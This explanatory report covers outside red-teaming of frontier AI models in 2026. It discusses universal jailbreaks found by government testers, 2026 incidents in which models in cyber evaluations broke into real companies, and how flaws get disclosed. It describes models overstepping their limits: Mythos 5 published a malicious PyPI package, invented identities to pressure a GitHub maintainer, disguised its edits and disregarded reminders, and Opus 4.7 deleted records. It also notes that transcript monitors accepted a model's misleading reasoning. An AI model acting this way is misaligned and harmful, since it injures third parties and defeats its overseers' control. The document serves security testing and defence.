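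OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation alerts. With account bans switched on, most attackers would probably have lost their accounts before they succeeded. OpenAI checked its enforcement by sending two days of other red teamers' traffic through its normal process, and its reviewers banned everyone who had been active.

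### What the other outside testers found

OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They tried to get as much dangerous information as possible on a chosen topic from a pre-release version of the agent. They made 179 submissions, each with one or more conversations. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious.

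Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk (there were also 16 testers, by coincidence). This share, about 9%, isn't an attack success rate, because testers chose what to submit and the system card doesn't count their failed attempts. For each of the 16, OpenAI either made a change or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many led to a change.

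FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses that let it get past some layers of defence but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. It also pointed out that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might get past all the defences.

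A different kind of study tested whether the agent would help a beginner with bad intentions. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. Average scores were 51% with the agent and 45% without it on one topic, and 37% with it and 38% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, and it found none, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

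### GPT-5.6 and the cyber safeguards

A year later, AISI tested safeguards against cyberattacks, and the results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, describes several rounds of testing on the new family of models. AISI's testers could again read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

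They found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. Some jailbreaks confuse a model so much that its help is worthless, but the jailbroken model appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

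AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, which weakens a central part of OpenAI's case for releasing the models. The company argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon find the attack impractical. The remaining protection is that a real attacker would need more time to find a jailbreak and might lose the account while trying.

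OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best one allowed the model to complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards on. After further changes, the model completed none under the same attack. Four private red-teaming firms also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated all their findings before launch. Both results describe attacks that OpenAI already knew about, whereas AISI was looking for new ones and kept finding them.

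In an earlier test, in spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but here too AISI could not check the final version, because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI strengthened its defences again for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the largest GPT-5.6 model, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Some of that gain may come from the choice of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat older models.

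The company also repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds and found no significant loss of protection. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for a serious one. But the card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't include a round by AISI, which had succeeded every time with GPT-5.6. Until AISI or a similarly skilled team reports on Astra's safeguards, it is hard to know how much of the improvement would hold up against a new attack.

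### How long does a jailbreak take?

AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A count of successes therefore can't show whether safeguards are improving. The time an expert needs to find one is a better measure. The table combines the report's figures with those for the two later models.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
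|---|---|---|
| Leading system from 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours" |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is about fortyfold. Testers broke the first system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, and they needed a new jailbreak for the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. But both systems were among the best defended at the time, and the tests covered one of the best-defended topics. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other systems.

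The cyber figures aren't part of the same trend, because the topic, the models and possibly the testers' access were different. But they suggest that after another year of work, cyber safeguards weren't much harder to break than the best biological ones had been. One likely reason is that security professionals need help with many of the same tasks as attackers, so a strict filter would block a lot of legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the monitoring system caught 95% of high-risk biological cases but only 81% of cyber ones.

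More capable models aren't automatically safer either. Using data from a public contest with Gray Swan, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097, where 1 would mean a perfect relationship). Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much work the company had put into its defences.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the number of alerts they trigger and the cost of their computing will matter more than expert time.

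### Deep access on the company's terms

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both government teams, giving them access to its Claude models at several stages of development and to the classifiers used to detect jailbreaks. The teams found several prompt injections and a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

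The faults it uncovered are the strongest argument for this kind of access. CAISI's combined attack depended on knowledge of how the agent was built, and AISI could learn from each failure because it could read the monitor's reasoning. Weekly contact let OpenAI fix one weakness while AISI looked for the next. A single test just before launch would have left little time for any of this.

Privileged access makes the results harder to interpret because, as OpenAI points out, some of AISI's findings would have been much harder for a real attacker to make. But attackers have more people and more time than a government team, and only one of them has to find a jailbreak and share it.

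The tests are weaker as public evidence. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for what the teams found. Accounts of the CAISI case disagree on a basic fact. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the two flaws were useless, while OpenAI attributes that judgement to CAISI. OpenAI's version is first-hand and probably correct, but CAISI could have resolved the disagreement by publishing a short account.

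OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's unfavourable results on GPT-5.6, including the prediction of more jailbreaks, but the results appear deep in a long document. The summary at the top lists the six most important things to know. It mentions that outside testers looked for gaps, but not that AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round.

The access is also voluntary, and politics can interrupt it. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the American government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. AISI continued some work with OpenAI's models, publishing a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations three days after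 those reports.

The US side has also become less transparent. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Even a tester independent of the developer can rely on a government that has its own interests in the result.

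AISI's *Incident Report* on its cyber tests of July 2026 shows that government testers can also cause harm themselves. But the government teams that tested ChatGPT Agent found faults that earlier testing had missed, and OpenAI repaired them quickly, so the arrangement is worth keeping. Its main weakness would be easy to fix. After each round, the government team could publish how long it spent, how many universal jailbreaks it found and whether it retested the final version, without giving attackers any help.

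## Outside tests that reached real companies

External testers can cause the kind of harm they are looking for. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, three AI developers and AISI disclosed that models had attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. The developers' cases came from test environments run by Irregular, a security start-up, where a mistake had left an internet connection open. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its own testing.

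### Why testers remove the safeguards

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. A tester builds a network for an invented company and hides a piece of data, the "flag", on one of its machines. An AI agent has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. AISI uses larger simulated networks called cyber ranges, where the agent may have to get through several connected systems.

Testers switch off the classifiers that normally block requests for hacking help to measure the model's full ability. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) kept their safety training. But with the classifiers off, only that training and the test environment's isolation keep an agent from reaching other people's systems.

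Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why these tests are also unusually likely to go wrong. They favour persistence in getting round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will eventually turn up.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that models in one of its own evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three incidents on 24 July, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

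Anthropic's own search missed a fourth incident, which the company came across in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet. It found no other case of similar severity.

| Disclosed by | Model | What happened outside the test | Runs |
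|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it couldn't abort its task | 1 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | 4 |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | 1 |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 1 |
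| OpenAI | Not named | Broke into a website whose domain matched the fictional target's name | Not given |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Hacked a third-party service that Meta didn't identify | Not given |

Irregular told OpenAI about the website on 29 July. According to OpenAI (2026), the model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data, but had not finished its audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention a name clash, so they may be describing the same exercise, but neither identifies the company that owned the domain.

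The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) reports that Meta made its disclosure on 6 August, but gives little detail. The article also groups the Hugging Face break-in with the Irregular cases, although OpenAI treats the break-in as separate.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were both falsely told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. In the Mythos 5 run, the model read a document in the simulated company about a Python package that staff would install. The package didn't exist, and the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from.

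The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It tried many providers, looked for a phone number to register with one, and tried to get money to pay for the number. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

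### The UK institute's open connection

AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, with internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the same count. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs.

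Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

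The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with directions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Nine runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would go out of bounds on its own, because some agents could build on the work of earlier ones.

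On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but agents had been acting out of scope since 25 July. AISI had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran, so if the agent hadn't used Tor, it might have continued for longer.

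AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that they couldn't. It didn't specify what they could do with the internet connection, and AISI thinks this omission may have contributed. It had not previously been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed to be told not to deceive strangers. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went outside.

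### A configuration error or misaligned models?

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Its prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so the models could arguably assume that whatever they reached was part of the exercise. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that there was no "sandbox escape". Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". The Next Web blames the industry's reliance on one small supplier, whose mistake affected three developers at once.

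By September Anthropic had changed its mind and thought its models had shown biased reasoning, meaning they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Most of the evidence concerns Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

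Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package. When Anthropic added signs of a real network, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, much as it had without those signs. When Anthropic stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

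The configuration explains less of the UK case, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the GitHub attack for AISI in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more Mythos 5 agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

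The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it may have suspected it was being tested.

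One weakness of these replays is that they are simulations, so a model that calls its target simulated is right. They also begin partway through an attack, and models tend to continue what they have started. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the permitted targets just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The case for misalignment is strongest for Mythos 5, which kept looking for email accounts, phone numbers and money long after the exercise had stopped looking like one. The case is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the test, because the names matched and the test network could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so better instructions would probably have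 helped.

The problem persists in newer models. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a capture-the-flag test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from its internal research model, which stopped after identifying its target as real, but in most replays of that run the model carried on. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, like the one on GitHub, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

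An outside tester doesn't have to settle the argument about the models' reasoning. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, regardless of that reasoning. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What changed and who has checked

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It has since resumed them, with new rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asks these testers to:

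- run the agent in a sealed environment that can contact only the model, and confirm this before every evaluation
- keep the keys that give access to the model outside that environment
- have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test begins
- check that the task has a solution, since agents look elsewhere when they can't reach their target
- list the permitted targets and actions in the prompt
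- monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Testers also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as simulated. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will first work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside the test's scope.

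A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. Anthropic found that its new software for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A separate set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

Irregular paused the evaluations, and affected third parties received notices. An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, but its August statement contains no finished rules.

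AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that AISI has tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. Most testing could then resume. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds that credentials should expire quickly and that operators should rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying on prompts alone.

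Outsiders have confirmed some of what happened. GitHub, for example, agreed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of AISI's incident, though the two teams shared findings as they worked. METR's reviews should be more independent. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets it see confidential records and question staff. AISI has also arranged to share its transcripts with METR.

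But those reviews cover the incidents and the models' behaviour, while the evidence that the new controls work comes mainly from the organisations that introduced them. AISI had support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is more outside help than the others have reported, but helping to build a control is different from testing it independently.

### Rules for testing a live school platform

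Many tests of a learning platform need few of these precautions. A person who types essays into a grader can't accidentally reach another company's network. The risk rises when a team uses an AI agent as the attacker, or tests a service that real pupils are using.

The safest arrangement is to run agents only on a sealed copy of the platform. A copy won't reveal every fault in the connections to the school's real email and file storage, so people should test those by hand on the live service, using synthetic accounts. Testing by hand is slower, but a person can stop as soon as something looks wrong.

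The synthetic accounts should cover a whole invented school, including teachers and parents, and the team should control all their email addresses. Someone also has to check that the school's name and web domain don't belong to anyone else. Every invented record should carry a tag, and the team should treat any record without one as real. Monitoring software can then check for the tag, so nobody has to rely on an agent to judge whether a child is real. On the live service, access-control tests should request only these invented records, and the accounts should expire at the end of each day's testing.

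Before each session with an agent, the team should try to connect from the agent's machine to an outside website that the team owns. If the attempt succeeds, the session shouldn't start. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that their connection was open, so a network diagram or a supplier's assurance isn't enough.

The written agreement should also state when testing must stop:

| Stop when | What happened in 2026 |
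|---|---|
| A record without the synthetic tag appears | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real |
| The agent contacts a system or account that isn't on the permitted list | Mythos 5 registered accounts with outside services |
| The agent writes to anyone outside the invented school | An agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code |
| The target goes offline or the task proves impossible | Agents that couldn't reach their targets looked for others |
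| Monitoring fails or nobody is watching it | AISI's agents acted out of scope for up to three days before the alert |

The team and the platform's maker should each name someone who can end the test without asking permission. Each of these people needs a way to cut the agent's network connection from outside its machine, and should try it before testing starts. Sending the agent a message to stop is a poor substitute, because Mythos 5 quickly disregarded reminders.

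The team should reset the copy after every run, or one agent may build on what another left behind, as happened at AISI. On the live service, it should delete its accounts, uploaded files and anything it added to the tutor's memory. Otherwise, a worksheet with hidden instructions could remain in a shared library until a real pupil opens it.

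## How findings are reported and who must act on them

OpenAI fixed the flaws behind CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day. A flaw that the security company Mindgard reported in Cursor, an AI coding tool, stayed open for about seven months. The Cursor flaw doesn't look any harder to fix, but CAISI already had a working relationship with OpenAI, while nobody answered Mindgard's first email.

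### Five routes to the developer

A team can report a finding under a contract, through coordinated disclosure or through a bug bounty, or give it to the press. It can also make a finding during a public exercise, in which an organiser invites many people to attack a system together.

| Route | Who hears first | Who decides what the public learns | What pushes the developer to act |
|---|---|---|---|
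| Contract report | Developer | Usually the developer | It ordered the test |
| Coordinated disclosure | Developer or a coordinating body | Finder, after a fix or a deadline | The publication date |
| Bug bounty | Developer, often through a bounty platform | Developer, if the rules demand secrecy | Its own published rules |
| Press story | Reporters, then the company they ask for comment | Reporters | Embarrassment |
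| Public exercise | Organiser | Organiser and its partners | Often nothing |

Contract reports have an advantage because the developer has asked for them and may have engineers waiting. But even a well-connected tester can't count on a fix. The non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an opinion piece co-written by FAR.AI's head, reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

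Press stories work well for findings that any reader can understand. For example, Knowunity changed SchoolGPT after Forbes asked about its answers on fentanyl. Statistical findings are harder to report this way, because an article can quote a few contrasting passages but can't reproduce 100 behaviour plans.

### What a usable report contains

A developer that receives a vague report has to reconstruct the test before it can fix anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and where the user was, because laws differ by location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website or inside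 other companies' products. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

Here is a report on the hidden line in an essay, with invented figures:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden text in an uploaded essay raises the mark |
| Product and version | Essay grader, release 4.2, live website; underlying model unknown; tested from England, 3–5 November 2026 |
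| Conditions | Ordinary pupil account; word-processor file with one line of white text; tester didn't know the marking criteria |
| Attempts and successes | 40 essays, each marked five times with the line and five times without; average mark rose by at least 5 points out of 100 for 26 essays (65%) |
| Control | A harmless hidden line raised the mark that much for 1 essay out of 40 |
| People affected | Pupils at any school that lets the grader mark uploaded files, including classmates competing for the same places; testers used only invented pupils |
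| Severity | High where the mark counts without a teacher reading the essay, moderate elsewhere |
| Suggested fix | Immediately: hold each mark until a teacher confirms it. Later: give the grader only the text that a teacher can see, and flag the rest |
| Evidence | All 120 files and 600 marks, with the time of each request |
| Publication | After a fix, or on 4 February 2027, 90 days after the report |

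The control shows that the wording of the line matters, not just the presence of hidden text. With 40 essays, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, but the company would need to act even at 50%. The severity entry depends on how schools use the marks, which the company can find out but the testers can't. The suggested fix wouldn't stop a pupil from putting the line in plain sight, but a teacher might then spot it.

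If the same line also works on the underlying model outside the platform, the model's developer needs a report too, and other companies that use the model may also need one. Longpre and colleagues found that the finder normally has to contact each company separately.

A report should never include sexual images of children produced by a chatbot, even as evidence, because attaching them may be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems had any guidance on this for people reporting problems.

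### Why security flaws have an established route

Outsiders have been able to report software flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute since it opened in 1988. The center helps the affected companies agree on a fix and publishes an advisory once the fix is out. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret for a limited period, and no single company can hide it indefinitely.

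The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. A good notice is short. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), published one for a tool that connects AI assistants to its cloud. It lists the affected versions, names the version that fixes the problem and thanks the researchers who found it. A customer can compare the version numbers and know within a minute whether to upgrade.

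A bias finding is much harder to put in this form, because it describes a tendency and there is no agreed rate at which the product counts as broken. Retraining the model may take months and create a different bias. The platform's maker may blame the model's developer, who may reply that the platform's instructions caused the problem. A short notice also can't hold the test data that a reader would need to check the finding. Such data was also missing in the dispute over behaviour plans.

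Harmful answers have some of the same problems, and developers' bounty rules reflect this. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. It excludes jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private contests on particular harms, such as biological weapons. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A removable feature, such as Google's shortcut for behaviour plans, might meet the second condition, but a slight tendency across all of a model's feedback probably wouldn't.

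Uncertain success rates can't fully explain the difference, though. Prompt injections also work only some of the time, yet EchoLeak received official severity ratings like any other security flaw. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts an injection that hijacks a user's agent if it works at least 50% of the time. That threshold excludes flukes, but also attacks that would be useful to anyone willing to try several times. Bias findings could also have an official reporting route if developers agreed on what evidence to accept and who had to respond.

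### The 2025 proposal

In 2025 a group of 34 authors, led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed such a route for every kind of AI flaw, from made-up facts to racial bias. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), the proposal has three parts:

- A standard report form, with rules of good faith for the people who use it. They must avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly.
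- A legal and technical safe harbour for good-faith testers.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to all affected companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers did about them.

The safe harbour matters because testing usually breaks the rules users agree to. A tester has to request forbidden output to find out whether the model will produce it. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy may not cover all AI research.

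A coordination centre would help most with flaws that affect several models. Without one, a tester might spend a day filling in forms for a dozen organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

### Why developers hesitate

Developers' objections are easiest to find in the rules of their own programmes. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but excludes jailbreaks and problems with a model's alignment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek says prompt injections are excluded too, but Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. Google says fixing the excluded problems takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist, and it asks people to report them through buttons in the product instead.

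Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, since a developer can often stop a known jailbreak quickly but needs much longer to make a model resist new ones. That may justify paying less for jailbreak reports, but hardly justifies providing no way to submit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons and found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak.

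Secrecy is a more serious concern. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons could do great damage if its finder published it before it was fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for this kind of jailbreak, but only for people they have accepted and who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement requires finders to keep even fixed flaws secret unless the company consents to publication. It is also unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may tell the other if it works on both companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a sensible compromise. The prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret, but the finder could describe the problem in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could always inform governments and other affected developers.

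Developers may also fear lawsuits. A written report proves that the company knew about a danger, which could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this may partly explain developers' silence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Understaffing could also explain this, so the episode doesn't show that lawyers were involved.

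### What companies had adopted by late 2026

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to exempt testers from some of its terms of service, and to support them if someone else makes a claim against them. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne page, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The scheme is voluntary, and the announcement names no adopters.

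It also covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the maker of a learning platform adopted it, an outsider could safely test the dashboard and the records. But if the tutor ran on another company's model, that company could still close the tester's account for attempting jailbreaks.

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening jailbreak reporting to the public, though only for cyberattacks. After the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in 2026, the company opened a reporting channel that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It also published a scale for rating these jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and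 Gleave point out that the company's rules for biological and chemical weapons remained much more restrictive, and attribute the difference to government pressure.

The standard form now exists as FLARE-AI, free software that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts. It requires six answers, asks further questions only when relevant, and produces a file that several organisations can read. Its connections include CERT/CC, which can issue CVE numbers and contact other affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But when Zhu and colleagues announced FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

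In August Nvidia and an industry alliance drafted a separate scheme for sharing findings about AI security incidents (Mboizi, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*). The form and the safe harbour now exist, and CERT/CC could plausibly host the coordination centre. But a developer can still ignore a report that arrives through any of them.

### One standard and many unpatched programs

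Even for ordinary security flaws, the established route for reporting them depends on someone maintaining the software. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI assistants to other programs, in November 2024 and handed it to an independent foundation a year later. Companies and volunteers have written many MCP servers, which are programs that each let an assistant use a particular service, such as a calendar or a file store.

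In November 2026, researchers at the security company Alt Security said they had found dozens of flaws in this software, some of which could expose private networks. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that developers had fixed the five flaws Alt Security had publicly identified, but many of the dozens it had reported privately remained unfixed.

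One of the fixed flaws was in Amazon's server for controlling its cloud services. The researchers got past some of the server's identity checks and performed unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon confirmed the flaw on 27 October, told users to upgrade and thanked the finder. Three other fixed flaws were in a tool that gives AI assistants access to stored source code, and could have exposed code and passwords.

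*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how five organisations, including a French government agency and an Indonesian city, each had to repair their own server. The flaw let an attacker make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf, possibly to systems that outsiders couldn't reach directly. Noa Hen, Alt Security's co-founder, said the main problem was how developers had used MCP, not the protocol itself. Repairs are therefore slow, because no central update can fix everyone's server.

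Some MCP servers no longer have anyone to repair them. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that serious flaws in these abandoned servers are going unpatched, and that AI coding agents install them because the servers appeared in the agents' training data. If nobody reads private reports about a server's flaws, it makes more sense to warn users publicly and ask the sites that distribute the software to remove it.

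Alt Security's figures don't show how badly the other developers behaved, because Matthews's article doesn't include the dates when they received the reports. Leaving a flaw unpatched for six months is more serious than leaving it for two weeks. Hen said that companies receive so many warnings that they can't fix everything. The researchers used an AI tool to speed up their search, and if AI makes flaws much easier to find but not to repair, the backlog of unfixed flaws will keep growing and clear severity ratings will become more important.

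### Mindgard and Cursor

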